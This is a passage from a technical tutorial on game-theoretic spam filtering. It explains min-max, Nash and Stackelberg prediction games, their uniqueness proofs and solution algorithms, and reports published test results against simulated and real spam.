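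Min-max training also wrongly treats legitimate senders as attackers. The deletion model applies to every message, so in training it also removes the words that help the colleague's "click for the meeting agenda" get through the filter. Removing "meeting" raises the score from −2.0 to −0.5, and removing "agenda" as well raises it to 0.5, so the filter blocks the message. No colleague would delete words to get a message blocked, yet protecting the message against these deletions may mean lowering the weights of words such as "click" that help catch spam.

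There is a case for some protection, because honest mail loses words by accident when people change topics. Globerson and Roweis also considered accidental changes, such as dead pixels in a camera. But a provider concerned only with spammers can leave legitimate messages unchanged during training. Brückner and colleagues mention this restriction as an option, and Dritsoula and colleagues build it into their game by giving ordinary users a fixed pattern of behaviour.

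### The case for the worst case

Globerson and Roweis had good reason to choose min-max over training against random deletions. Features might not disappear at random, and a worst-case classifier needs no theory of how they do disappear. It also needs no theory of what spammers want. To compute a Nash equilibrium, Brückner and colleagues have to assume that each player knows the other's cost function. If the provider has misjudged the spammer's income, it may train against the wrong changes to the spam and have no ceiling on its costs. The min-max ceiling also holds against a vandal or a spammer who makes mistakes.

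The learner still has to know what the attacker can do. The guarantee no longer holds if the spammer can change more than K words, and if K covers every word in the message, the filter has no words left to base a decision on. In the digit tests, Globerson and Roweis chose K by trying different values on held-out images with the same number of deleted pixels as the test images. An email provider has no such sample of next year's spam. It may find it easier to estimate how many words a spammer can change than how much the spammer earns, though either estimate would be a guess.

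Whether a provider should accept a higher cost against disguised spam to limit its worst-case cost depends on how likely a destructive attacker is. In the last table, suppose the attacker mimics personal mail with probability q, just to do harm, and otherwise sends disguised spam. The narrow filter then costs 2 + 8q on average and the broad one 3 + 3q, so the broad filter has the lower average cost only if more than one attack in five is destructive (q > 1/5). Even when q is lower, a provider that could survive a cost of 6 but not a cost of 10 might reasonably choose the broad filter.

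## When both sides choose at once: the Nash prediction game

A provider that thinks its attackers want money rather than damage can try to predict what they will send and fit the filter to that. But the spammer's best wording depends on the filter, and the best filter depends on the wording. A Nash equilibrium gets around this, because it is a filter and a rewriting that are best responses to each other. Let C_L and C_A be the cost functions of the learner and the attacker, and let x now stand for the whole collection of mail after rewriting. The pair (w\*, x\*) is an equilibrium if

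C_L(w\*, x\*) ≤ C_L(w, x\*) for every filter w

C_A(w\*, x\*) ≤ C_A(w\*, x) for every rewriting x

Brückner and colleagues call this contest a *Nash prediction game*. The provider computes both w\* and x\*, the rewriting it forecasts, but uses only w\* once the filter is finished.

### Four assumptions

Brückner and colleagues argue that playing the equilibrium is rational only if both players choose at the same time, both know the two cost functions and all the available moves, each minimises their own cost, and the game has exactly one equilibrium.

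Brückner's example of simultaneous choice is an email provider that filters its customers' outgoing mail. A spammer who rents an account there and guesses wrong about the filter will probably lose the account, and so has little chance to learn from the mistake. The provider can't wait to see what spammers send either, because other providers may block its servers if it lets spam out. The assumption that both sides choose at once is less accurate when attackers can test messages against a finished filter.

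The assumptions about knowledge and rationality won't always hold, because a provider can only guess what a spammer earns, and a vandal will accept higher costs to do harm. Most of the theory is about whether there is exactly one equilibrium, which mathematics can settle.

### Why two equilibria are a problem

Suppose a game has two equilibria, and the provider prepares for one while the senders play the other. Each side has made a sensible choice, but the combination can be arbitrarily bad for both.

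This can happen with the logistic costs, even for a single legitimate message. Suppose the message has one feature, its tone, which is 0 in the original. The sender can make it positive (formal) or negative (chatty). Both players want a low score, z = wx, because both want the message to arrive. With ρ_L = ρ_A = 0.2, the costs are

C_L = log(1 + e^(wx)) + 0.1w²

C_A = log(1 + e^(wx)) + 0.1x²

In one equilibrium, w = 1.18 and x = −1.18, so the filter treats formality as a sign of spam and the sender writes informally. In another, w = −1.18 and x = 1.18, so the filter treats informality as a sign of spam and the sender writes formally. Each player's cost is 0.36 in both. There is a third equilibrium at w = x = 0, where each player's cost is 0.69. But if the provider picks w = 1.18 from the first equilibrium and the sender picks x = 1.18 from the second, the score is 1.39, the filter blocks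 the message, and each player's cost is 1.75. If both penalties have a weight of 0.01 instead, the same mismatch gives each player a cost of about 4.6, and this cost grows without limit as the penalties shrink.

In a zero-sum game, the learner doesn't have this problem. The spy game of Dritsoula and colleagues is equivalent to a zero-sum game, so the defender's expected payoff is the same in every equilibrium.

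### When an equilibrium exists

Brückner and colleagues prove that a prediction game has at least one equilibrium under three conditions:

- Each player's loss is a convex, smooth function of the score. "Smooth" here means that it has a continuous second derivative.
- Each player's penalty is *strongly convex*, which means that it curves upwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount. The squared penalties on w and on changes to the mail both do this.
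- Each player's set of possible moves is non-empty, convex and *compact*. A convex set contains every point between any two of its members, and a compact set is bounded and includes its own edges.

Under these conditions, each player has exactly one best response to any move by the other, and that response shifts gradually as the move changes. If each player picks a single number, we can draw each pair of moves as a point in a square. The attacker's best responses then form an unbroken curve from the left edge to the right edge, and the learner's form one from the bottom to the top. The two curves must cross, and every crossing is an equilibrium. They can cross more than once, and Brückner draws a case with three crossings, one of which is worse for both players than another. When the moves involve thousands of words instead of two numbers, a fixed-point theorem proves that an equilibrium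 exists.

The argument fails if a player has to choose between discrete options. Suppose a filter can block only one of two wordings. The provider wants to block the wording the spammer uses, and the spammer wants to use the wording that isn't blocked, so no pair of choices is stable. One remedy is to let both players choose probability distributions over their moves, as in *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2016).

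Real words are also discrete, but the model allows fractions of a word to keep the set of moves convex. Brückner and colleagues say this typically makes the filter more defensive than it needs to be, though less so than a worst-case filter.

### When there is only one

The proof that an equilibrium is unique uses the slope of each player's cost with respect to that player's own choice. With one message and one feature, as before, the *pseudo-gradient* g consists of two slopes, that of C_L with respect to w and that of C_A with respect to x. It is called "pseudo" because the slopes come from different functions. At an equilibrium away from the edges of the allowed range, both slopes are zero.

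Now suppose that for any two different pairs of choices, p and q,

(g(p) − g(q)) · (p − q) > 0

Then p and q can't both be equilibria of this kind, because g would be zero at both and the left side would be zero too. A similar argument covers equilibria at the edges. So it is enough to show that g has this property, called strict monotonicity.

To do that, Brückner and colleagues differentiate g, which gives a matrix J, the *pseudo-Jacobian*. They show that J is *positive definite*, meaning that v · Jv > 0 for every v other than zero. For our single message, let v be a nudge of a to the weight w and b to the feature x. Then

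v · Jv = ℓ″(ax + bw)² + ρ_L a² + (ℓ′_L + ℓ′_A)ab + ρ_A b²

where ℓ′_L and ℓ′_A are the slopes of the two losses with respect to the score, and ℓ″ is their curvature (second derivative).

The term with ℓ″ can't be negative, because the losses are convex. But it only forms a perfect square if both losses have the same curvature, which is why the theorem requires this. The other three terms add up to something positive for every nudge if

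4ρ_L ρ_A > (ℓ′_L + ℓ′_A)²

So the penalties have to be strong enough to outweigh the slopes of the losses. With logistic losses, the two slopes have opposite signs on spam, and their sum lies between −1 and 1. On legitimate mail both slopes are positive, and their sum lies between 0 and 2. The right-hand side is therefore always below 4, and ρ_L ρ_A ≥ 1 is enough.

Legitimate mail makes the condition stricter, even though the players agree on it, because agreement can allow more than one equilibrium. In the example about tone, the players could agree in two different ways, which made two equilibria possible. If only spam could be rewritten, the same calculation for a training set that is half spam would require a product of just 1/8.

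For n messages, Brückner and colleagues treat the sender of each one as a separate player and obtain the condition

ρ_L ρ_A ≥ n Σ c_L,i c_A,i

where c_L,i and c_A,i are the two players' message weights. With equal weights of 1/n, the right-hand side is 1. If both players put nearly all their weight on the same quarter of the mail, it rises to about 4. If they care about different messages, it falls towards 0, because they then have little to do with each other.

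When the players' message weights differ, the theorem also requires that the cost of changing one message not depend on changes to the others. Squared distance meets this condition. A spammer's actual costs might not meet it if editing one template changes thousands of messages.

### What the conditions mean for a provider

The equal-curvature condition severely restricts the attacker's loss once the learner's is fixed, because two functions with the same curvature can differ only by a straight line. In the logistic case, the attacker's loss on spam is the learner's loss plus the score. For the original pill message that is 0.03 + 3.5 = 3.53, the figure given earlier. The players can still differ in their message weights and penalties, but the theorem doesn't cover a spammer who earns a flat amount for each delivered message.

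Under the condition ρ_L ρ_A ≥ 1, the learner must regularise more heavily when the attacker's penalty for changing messages is smaller. If ρ_A is 8, the value Brückner and colleagues used, ρ_L must be at least 0.125. If the penalty is ten times smaller, ρ_L must be at least 1.25.

A filter with all its weights at zero gives every message a score of 0, so its cost is log 2, or 0.69. The equilibrium filter can't have a higher cost, so its penalty, ½ρ_L‖w‖², can't exceed 0.69 either. This limits the length of w to about 3.3 when ρ_L = 0.125 and about 1.05 when ρ_L = 1.25. The five-word filter from the first section has a length of 2.9, which is within the first limit but exceeds the second.

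Brückner and colleagues think the condition matches intuition, since a lightly regularised filter would do badly anyway if the training mail is a poor guide to future mail. That is reasonable, but the condition only guarantees that the equilibrium is unique, and the filter at that equilibrium may still be poor. The condition is also sufficient but not necessary. In the example about tone, the extra equilibria appear only when ρ_L ρ_A is below 1/4.

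### The flaw in the 2009 proof

Brückner and Scheffer had claimed a theorem with much weaker conditions in 2009. It required the two losses to be convex and twice differentiable, with one increasing and the other decreasing in the score, and the penalties to be strictly convex. It didn't require equal curvature or penalties of any particular strength.

Christian Kanzow, a mathematician at the University of Würzburg, found an error in the proof. The proof splits the pseudo-Jacobian into two matrices, shows that the eigenvalues of each are positive, and concludes that the sum is positive definite. (An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a vector whose direction it leaves unchanged.) That would be fine for symmetric matrices, but these generally aren't symmetric. Here is a small example of what can go wrong:

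```
[1 3]   [1 0]   [2 3]
[0 1] + [3 1] = [3 2]
```

Both matrices on the left have only the eigenvalue 1. Their sum has the eigenvalues 5 and −1, so it is not positive definite.

Kanzow then joined Brückner and Scheffer to write the 2012 paper, which replaces the old theorem with the conditions above. The error meant the 2009 claim was unproven, not necessarily false.

### Finding the equilibrium

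The obvious way to look for an equilibrium is to let each player jump to their best response, over and over. This can fail even in a game with a unique equilibrium. Suppose each player picks one number, and the costs are

C_L = ½w² − 2xw

C_A = ½x² − x + wx

The learner's best response is w = 2x and the attacker's is x = 1 − w, so the equilibrium is w = 2/3, x = 1/3. If we start at (w, x) = (0, 1) and both players repeatedly switch to their best responses at the same time, the pair moves to (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, −1), (−2, 3) and (6, 3), further from the equilibrium each time.

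Brückner and colleagues give two algorithms that avoid this. One is a line search adapted from *Relaxation Methods for Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems with Inexact Line Search* (von Heusinger and Kanzow, 2008). It uses the *Nikaido-Isoda function*, which adds up how much each player would reduce its own cost by switching to another choice while the opponent's choice stays fixed. Let V be the largest total reduction available at the current pair of choices. V is never negative and is zero only at an equilibrium, so the algorithm reduces V toward zero.

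```
start with any filter w and the original mail x
repeat
    find the best filter against x and the best rewriting against w
    try moving (w, x) all the way to this new pair
    while V does not fall by enough, try a shorter move
    make the move
until (w, x) stops changing
```

In the small game, V = ½(w − 2x)² + ½(x − 1 + w)². At (0, 1), V is 2. Moving all the way to (2, 1) leaves V at 2, so the algorithm tries a shorter move. Moving halfway, to (1, 1), reduces V to 1.

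Each round of the line search takes a lot of computation, because finding a best response means training a complete filter or working out the best rewriting of every message. The *extragradient method* avoids this by using only the slopes of the two cost functions.

```
start with any filter w and the original mail x
repeat
    compute each player's slope at (w, x)
    take a trial step downhill, shortening it if necessary
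    compute the slopes again at the trial point
    return to (w, x) and step downhill using the new slopes
    if this leaves the allowed range, move to the nearest allowed point
until (w, x) stops changing
```

The trial step lets each player account for where the other is heading. At (0, 1) in the small game, the slopes are −2 for the learner and 0 for the attacker, so only the learner would move. After a trial step to (0.4, 1), the slopes are −1.6 and 0.4, so the attacker would move too. The method then returns to (0, 1) and uses these new slopes to step to about (0.38, 0.91), which brings both players closer to the equilibrium.

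If the uniqueness conditions hold, both algorithms converge to the equilibrium. To check this on real mail, Brückner and colleagues drew 400 emails at a time and started the algorithms from random points. Whenever the penalties satisfied the bound, the two algorithms reached the same filter, up to rounding error. They still did so when the product of the penalties was as low as a quarter of what the bound requires. With larger violations, some runs didn't converge, and others moved toward different equilibria.

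### The filters in the tests

With the logistic costs, the equilibrium filter is called *Nash logistic regression*. Brückner and colleagues also built a *Nash support vector machine*. An ordinary support vector machine uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − yz), which has a sharp corner and so breaks the smoothness condition. They replaced it with a similar loss that has a piece of a cosine curve in place of the corner. The uniqueness condition is almost the same, but with equal weights the product of the penalties must be greater than 1.

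They compared these with ordinary logistic regression, an ordinary support vector machine and a worst-case support vector machine. Like the filter of Globerson and Roweis, the worst-case version assumes that the attacker deletes the words whose removal does the most damage, here up to 25 from each spam message.

The mail came from four collections: 169,612 messages from an email provider (2007 to 2010), 128,117 from public mailing lists with added spam (1999 to 2006), 108,178 from private mailboxes (2005 to 2010) and 75,496 from TREC 2007, a public test collection that covers only a few months. Between 65% and 77% of each collection was spam. The filters trained on 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages, taken from the oldest mail in each collection.

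To save computation, Brückner and colleagues described each message by its position relative to the 400 training messages instead of by hundreds of thousands of words. The attacker in the model can therefore only blend existing training messages, and can't introduce a word like "p1lls" if no training message contains it.

### Against a simulated spammer

In one test, Brückner and colleagues computed the equilibrium rewriting for a fresh sample of 400 old messages and ran the filters on the rewritten messages. They scored each filter by its *F-measure*, which combines the share of blocked messages that are spam with the share of spam that the filter blocks. A perfect filter scores 1.

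| Collection | Ordinary, unchanged mail | Nash, unchanged mail | Ordinary, altered mail | Nash, altered mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | 0.957 | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.925 |
| Mailing lists | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.958 | 0.976 |
| Private | 0.961 | 0.944 | 0.903 | 0.912 |
| TREC 2007 | 0.980 | 0.979 | 0.955 | 0.961 |

(Both filters here are forms of logistic regression.)

The Nash filter did better on altered mail in every collection and slightly worse on unchanged mail, so whether it is worth using depends on how often attacks occur. On the provider's mail, it scores 0.033 lower when there is no attack and 0.013 higher when there is one, so its average score is higher only if more than about 72% of the mail batches are altered. On the mailing lists, the break-even point is about 14%.

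The test favoured the Nash filter, because the attacker used the exact cost formula that the filter had trained against. Brückner and colleagues call the set-up "semi-artificial" and say they can't be certain that real spammers play a Nash equilibrium. Nobody checked whether any spammer rewrites mail this way.

The model lets the simulated attacker rewrite legitimate mail as well as spam. In a test on the provider's collection, the attacker facing Nash logistic regression added about 22 words to each spam message and removed 31, but changed fewer than two words in each legitimate message. This is probably because most legitimate messages already have low scores, so their senders have little to gain from changing them. Treating legitimate senders as part of the attacker therefore seems to distort the forecast less than one might expect.

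### On later mail

A second test used real mail that arrived after the training messages. Brückner and colleagues divided the later mail in each collection into 20 periods, trained each kind of filter 20 times on different samples, and compared the filters in every period, which gave 80 comparisons for each pair of filter kinds. They counted a win when the difference was statistically significant.

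| | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Nash logistic regression against ordinary logistic regression | 59 | 5 |
| Nash logistic regression against the worst-case support vector machine | 57 | 5 |
| Nash support vector machine against the worst-case one | 57 | 3 |
| Worst-case support vector machine against the ordinary one | 20 | 30 |

In the last row, worst-case training lost more often than it won against a filter that ignores the attacker. The Nash filters did well against both. On TREC 2007 the methods performed about equally, and Brückner and colleagues suggest this is because the mail had hardly changed in such a short time.

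The 57 wins come from four collections, and the same trained filters appear in every period, so they don't count as 57 independent pieces of evidence. The mail also changed for many reasons besides spammers' reactions to filters, so a win doesn't show that the filter predicted the spammers' moves. The F-measure doesn't account for the fact that blocking a legitimate message is much worse than letting spam through.

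It's also unclear how much of the advantage over worst-case training comes from the equilibrium. The worst-case filter in these tests accounts only for deletions, while the Nash filters also account for additions. Brückner and Scheffer's 2009 tests included another filter that treats the attacker's loss as the exact negative of the learner's but keeps both players' squared penalties. It did slightly better than the Nash filter on a public collection and about equally well on a private one. Both filters beat the worst-case support vector machine, which Brückner and Scheffer attribute to the squared penalties. So when the players give messages the same weights, a better penalty may matter more than modeling the attacker's aims correctly.

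The Nash filter had a clearer advantage in a 2009 test in which the players' weights differed. The provider had to pay to store every message it didn't block, in proportion to file size, while the spammer cared equally about every spam message and not at all about legitimate mail. For almost any share of legitimate mail delivered, the Nash filter needed less storage than the other filters, often by several standard errors. This comparison bears most directly on the case for general-sum games, because a zero-sum model can't represent the difference in costs. The 2012 tests used equal weights and didn't repeat it.

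### Time, data and the missing parameter

Training a Nash filter with the line search took up to 150 times as long as training the corresponding ordinary filter. The extragradient method was also slow, because it often needed several thousand rounds, and it's unclear from the tests which method is faster. On the provider's mail, the Nash filters' advantage shrank as the training sets grew from 50 to 3,200 messages. A large provider with millions of labelled messages might therefore gain little from the extra computation, although nobody tested sets of that size.

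Recent mail was almost no help in choosing ρ_A but was more useful for choosing ρ_L. The provider can always choose ρ_A large enough that ρ_L ρ_A ≥ 1, which gives the game it solves a unique equilibrium. But if real spammers can change their messages more easily than such a large ρ_A implies, they are playing a different game, which may have other equilibria.

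## When the filter is fixed first: the Stackelberg prediction game

A Nash filter is appropriate when the spammer has to guess what the filter looks like. But many spammers can find out by opening an account with the provider, sending it a draft, and changing a few words at a time until the message reaches the inbox. The provider can't answer every test message with a new filter, because the current one is already sorting everybody's mail. In effect, the provider moves first and the spammer chooses wording in response to the filter.

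Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, call this contest a *Stackelberg prediction game*. The learner is the *leader* and commits to the weights w. The attacker is the *follower*, who sees w and then rewrites the mail. (In a few other models, the attacker leads.)

The Stackelberg model lets the follower see w exactly, which overstates what a test account reveals. Lowd and Meek's attacker, who could only check whether messages arrived, typically needed 10,000 or more test messages to find one good disguise. A real spammer probably knows less than the follower but more than a player in the Nash game.

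The spammer needs to do less reasoning in the Stackelberg model, though. In the Nash game, the spammer has to work out the equilibrium and play it, and both sides can do badly if there are several equilibria. In the Stackelberg game, the filter is already fixed, so the spammer only has to find the rewriting that minimizes their cost function. In both models, the learner has to know the attacker's cost function.

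### Gaining by commitment

Suppose a provider can either tolerate bulk mail honestly labelled "advertisement" or block all the bulk mail it recognises. Spammers can either label their mail or disguise it. The costs are invented, and the provider's cost is listed first.

| | Label | Disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerate labelled bulk mail | 2, −2 | 4, −1 |
| Block all bulk mail | 1, 0 | 3, −1 |

Blocking costs the provider less in both columns, so it is the best response to anything the spammers do. Against a blocking filter, the spammers earn 1 from disguised mail and nothing from labelled mail, so they disguise their mail. This pair of choices is the only Nash equilibrium, and the provider's cost is 3. Min-max leads to the same filter, because the provider's worst cost is 3 if it blocks and 4 if it doesn't.

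If the provider commits to tolerance and the spammers can see this, they label their mail, because labelled mail earns them 2 and disguised mail earns them 1. The provider's cost falls from 3 to 2, and the spammers' profit rises from 1 to 2. Tolerance is worse for the provider than blocking against any fixed behaviour, but committing to it lowers the provider's cost here because it changes what the spammers do.

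As in the first section's example, the provider benefits from being unable to switch. If the spammers expected the provider to begin blocking once the labels appeared, they would disguise their mail from the start.

If the spammers' best response is always unique, a provider that commits to a filter first can't do worse than in a Nash equilibrium in which neither side randomizes. It could commit to the Nash filter, and the spammers would reply with the Nash wording. It also can't do worse than min-max, because the spammers' best response is one of the rewritings that min-max already guards against. Committing to a random choice among filters can help further.

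Both guarantees depend on the provider being right about what spammers want. Suppose a share q of the spammers disguise their mail whatever the filter does, perhaps because their customers never open anything labelled as advertising. The provider's average cost is then 2 + 2q under tolerance and still 3 under blocking, so tolerance is better only if fewer than half the spammers behave this way.

### One minimisation inside another

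For a filter with many weights, the learner's problem is

min over w of ( max over x in B(w) of C_L(w, x) )

where B(w) is the set of rewritings that minimise the attacker's cost C_A(w, x). This looks like the min-max formula, but there x could be anything in a fixed set X. Here x has to be a best response to the particular filter w. It is a *bilevel* optimisation problem, because the learner has to solve the attacker's problem to find out what any single filter would cost.

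The "max" matters only when the attacker has several equally good responses. Brückner and Scheffer assume the attacker then picks the worst one for the learner, which is the *pessimistic* rule. *Gradient Methods for Solving Stackelberg Games* (Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2019) contrasts this with the *optimistic* rule, where the attacker picks the best one for the learner. If disguised spam also earned 2 under the tolerant filter in the table, an optimistic provider would expect a cost of 2 and tolerate labelled mail, while a pessimistic one would expect a cost of 4 and block everything. The provider might break the tie by making labelled mail slightly more profitable, for instance by displaying it more prominently.

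Bilevel problems are NP-hard even when every cost and constraint is linear. Brückner and Scheffer trace the main difficulty to limits on what the attacker can write. For example, a word can't occur fewer than zero times. As the learner gradually changes a weight, the attacker's best rewriting may run into such a limit and suddenly stop changing. The learner's cost then has a kink, where an algorithm has no slope to follow. Brückner and Scheffer say that general methods for bilevel problems work only on small problems and may not reach even a local optimum.

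They avoid this problem by letting each feature take any value, including a fraction or a negative number, and by requiring the attacker's loss to be convex and smooth.

### How the follower rewrites a message

With the limits gone, calculus gives the attacker's response. If all messages have equal weight, the attacker chooses the new message x′ to minimise

ℓ_A(w·x′) + ρ_A · ½‖x′ − x‖²

where ℓ_A is the attacker's loss. At the minimum, the slope with respect to every feature is zero:

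ℓ′_A(w·x′) · w + ρ_A (x′ − x) = 0

Rearranging this gives

x′ = x + τw, with τ = −ℓ′_A(w·x′) / ρ_A

The attacker changes each word in proportion to its weight in the filter. A change in any other direction would add to the manipulation cost without lowering the score any further. The new score is w·x + τ‖w‖², so the learner needs only one unknown number, τ, for each message, instead of a new value for each of several hundred thousand words. (If the messages have different weights, τ is also multiplied by n·c_A,i.)

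Take the five-word filter from the first section, for which ‖w‖² is 8.5, with the logistic attacker loss and ρ_A = 8. For the pill message, τ is about −0.116. The attacker removes 23% of "pills" and 12% of "cheap" and adds 17% of "meeting", which lowers the score from 3.5 to 2.5. The score of the colleague's message about the agenda only drops from −2.0 to −2.1, because that message was likely to arrive anyway. It never mentioned pills, but because we removed the limits, it ends up containing −0.03 of the word.

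Brückner and Scheffer found the same difference between spam and legitimate mail when they counted word changes in real messages. With ρ_A = 4, the simulated senders added or removed about 32 words per spam message and 3 per legitimate one. With ρ_A = 64, they changed about 16 words per spam message and practically none in legitimate mail.

To train the filter, the learner puts the new scores into its own cost formula and searches for w and all the τ values together. The combined problem is not convex, even though the attacker's part is, so standard software can find a filter that no small adjustment would improve, but a very different filter might still be better.

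### When the attacker's loss is the score itself

The calculation is simplest if the attacker's loss is linear, ℓ_A(z) = z. Its slope is always 1, so τ is −1/ρ_A when all messages have equal weight, and every score falls by ‖w‖²/ρ_A. For a filter with weights w = (2, 1) and ρ_A = 10, the drop is 5/10 = 0.5. A spam message that scored 0.4 now scores −0.1 and gets through.

The drop grows with the square of the weights, so larger weights give spammers more reason to rewrite. A learner who moves first can take this into account. Suppose a spam message has a single word, x = 1, and ρ_A is again 10. We ignore the penalty on large weights to keep the arithmetic simple. The spammer's best response to a weight w is x′ = 1 − w/10.

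In the Nash game, the learner treats x′ as given and wants to increase w whenever x′ is positive, because a larger weight raises the score. The only equilibrium is w = 10 and x′ = 0, where the spammer removes the word altogether and the message scores 0. A learner who commits first knows that the score will be w(1 − w/10), so it chooses w = 5, where the score is highest. The spammer then removes only half the word, and the message scores 2.5. The learner's logistic loss falls from 0.69 to 0.08 and the spammer's cost from 5 to 3.75, so both do better under a milder filter, as with the labelled mail.

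The linear version is closely related to the *support vector machine with uneven margins*, which Li and Shawe-Taylor published in 2003 for sorting Chinese documents. An ordinary support vector machine has zero loss on a message only if the score is at least 1 for spam or at most −1 for legitimate mail. If every score will later fall by 0.5, the learner should require at least 1.5 for spam, while −0.5 is low enough for legitimate mail. These are the requirements of a machine with uneven margins. Brückner and Scheffer show that each such machine corresponds to a linear Stackelberg game with suitable parameters, and vice versa. If the attacker's penalty for rewriting is very high, the drop shrinks to zero and the result is the ordinary machine.

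Brückner and Scheffer say that uneven margins fit the intuition that spam changes a lot and legitimate mail hardly at all. But the formula relaxes the requirement on legitimate mail because it assumes that honest senders lower their scores as much as spammers do. If only the spammers rewrote their mail, spam would still need a score of 1.5, but legitimate mail would need −1, as before.

Because every score falls by the same amount, this attacker also never changes how the filter ranks messages. If the provider can freely choose the score at which blocking starts, it can get the same filter without solving a game, by training an ordinary support vector machine and then lowering that threshold by ‖w‖²/ρ_A.

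### The 2011 spam tests

Brückner and Scheffer tested three Stackelberg filters, with logistic, linear and worst-case attackers respectively. The worst-case attacker's loss is the learner's loss with the sign reversed. They used the same mail, training set size and 80 comparisons per pair of methods as in the later Nash tests. The table shows the number of significant differences, with wins listed first.

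| Opponent | Stackelberg filter, logistic attacker | Nash logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary support vector machine | 69–6 | 72–0 |
| Ordinary logistic regression | 57–5 | 72–0 |
| Worst-case support vector machine | 30–18 | 40–6 |
| Stackelberg filter, worst-case attacker | 48–9 | 57–2 |
| Stackelberg filter, linear attacker | 23–10 | 33–17 |
| Each other | 16–14 | 14–16 |

Brückner and Scheffer's main finding is that the logistic Stackelberg filter won more often than it lost against every other method. It beat the worst-case version 48 times and lost to it 9 times, which is some evidence for modelling a spammer as someone who wants to get messages delivered rather than to cause damage.

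The Stackelberg filter's 16-to-14 margin over the Nash filter is weak evidence that it is better. Only 30 of the 80 comparisons showed a significant difference, and 30 tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about 86% of the time. Against four of the five other opponents, the Nash filter had more wins and fewer losses than the Stackelberg filter. Against the fifth, the Nash filter had 33 wins and 17 losses, while the Stackelberg filter had 23 wins and 10 losses.

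A larger test of the same kind wouldn't have settled it either. The advantage of moving first comes from how the spammer responds to the filter, but the test used archived mail. Its senders had written for the filters in use at the time and had never seen the ones in the test. Brückner and Scheffer were also still relying on their flawed 2009 theorem, so the Nash filters in the test may have come from games with several equilibria.

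The extra training time mattered less for the linear version, which trained fastest of the game-based filters. As in the Nash tests, the advantage over ordinary filters shrank as the training sets grew, while the differences in training time widened.

### When every loss is a square

In the logistic game, the learner cannot be sure it has found the best filter. But algorithms can find the best filter in one family of Stackelberg prediction games, even with thousands of features. In this family, the learner predicts a number and both players have squared losses.

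People who apply for health insurance may shade their answers to get a lower premium, an example given by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss*. The insurer wants its prediction to match the applicant's true risk y. The applicant wants the prediction to be some other number, the target t, and chooses the altered answers x′ to minimise

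(w·x′ − t)² + g‖x′ − x‖²

where g is the weight on the manipulation cost. As before, the best response has the form x′ = x + τw, and this time τ = (t − w·x′)/g. Multiplying by w and solving for the new prediction gives

w·x′ = (g · w·x + ‖w‖² · t) / (g + ‖w‖²)

The prediction after manipulation is a weighted average of the honest prediction and the target. Suppose a winery wants a rating of 7 for a wine whose honest prediction is 3. With ‖w‖² = 1 and g = 4, the prediction after manipulation is (4 · 3 + 1 · 7)/5 = 3.8, so the target gets one fifth of the weight. A larger ‖w‖² would increase that share.

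The learner then chooses the w that brings these averages as close as possible to the true values. This is a single minimisation, because the formula has replaced the attacker's problem. It is still not convex, since w also appears in the denominator.

Squared losses are reasonable for ratings and premiums but awkward for spam. If the spammer's target is a score of −1, the squared loss is 4 both at a score of 1, where the filter blocks the message, and at −3, where the message arrives safely. The model also has no limits on the features, so a winery could report any alcohol content, though it would incur a penalty.

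### From two hours to a fraction of a second

In 2020, Bishop, Tran-Thanh and Gerding published the first method that finds the best w for this game. According to Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss*, it works by *bisection*. The algorithm picks a value for the learner's smallest possible error and checks whether any w gives a smaller error. The result rules out half of the remaining range, and the algorithm repeats the check on the other half. Each check is a *semidefinite program*, an optimisation problem in which a matrix must have no negative eigenvalues. Solvers handle these programs reliably but take a long time on large ones, and the method typically needed to solve about 30.

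Wang and colleagues noticed that the guess could be one of the unknowns in the semidefinite program, so solving one program is enough. They then found a change of coordinates that splits the matrix condition into many small conditions, roughly one for each feature. This gives a *second-order cone program*, which is much faster to solve. However, changing the coordinates requires finding all the eigenvalues and eigenvectors (a spectral decomposition) of a matrix with one more row than there are features. The time this takes grows roughly with the cube of the number of features.

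The 2022 paper avoids the decomposition by changing the variables again. Write a for ‖w‖²/g and define

w̃ = 2w / (√g (1 + a)), ã = (a − 1) / (a + 1)

Then ‖w̃‖² + ã² = 1, so w̃ and ã together are a point on a sphere of radius 1. The prediction after manipulation becomes

(√g/2) · w̃·x + ½(1 + ã) · t

which has no denominator and is linear in the new variables. In the wine example, a = 0.25, so ã = −0.6 and w̃ = 0.8w. The formula gives 0.8 · 3 + 0.2 · 7 = 3.8 again. The learner now has an ordinary least-squares problem, except that the solution has to lie on the sphere. If the original problem has a best w, the learner can recover it from a best point on the sphere with w = √g · w̃/(1 − ã).

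Mathematicians had studied problems of this type for decades, and several fast solvers already existed. A Krylov method, which builds the solution by repeatedly multiplying by the data matrix, did best in the tests. It can skip the zeros in the matrix, which saves a lot of time on data like emails, where each message contains only a few of the words in the vocabulary. Wang and colleagues show that the time to get within ε of the best cost grows as N/√ε, apart from logarithmic factors, where N is the number of nonzero entries.

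The latest method, from April 2026, appears in *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (Wei, Xu and colleagues, 2026). It keeps two copies of the solution, one that is free to fit the data and one that has to stay on the sphere. The algorithm updates them in turn and pulls them together until they agree. Each update of the free copy requires solving a linear system with the same matrix, so the algorithm factorises that matrix once and reuses the result.

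All three papers include an artificial problem with 1,000 samples and 2,000 features, which gives an idea of the progress.

| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Bisection (2020 method, timed in 2021) | 7,496 |
| One semidefinite program (2021) | 178 |
| Second-order cone program (2021), with decomposition | 0.78 |
| Krylov method on the sphere (2022) | 0.06 |
| Two copies with one factorisation (2026) | 0.26 |

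The runs used different computers and different values of g (0.01 in the first three rows and 0.1 in the last two), so small differences in the table are not meaningful. Wang and colleagues reported in 2021 that their cone program was more than 20,000 times faster than bisection, but this ratio leaves out the decomposition, which took slightly longer than the cone program. With the decomposition included, the method was about 9,700 times faster than bisection.

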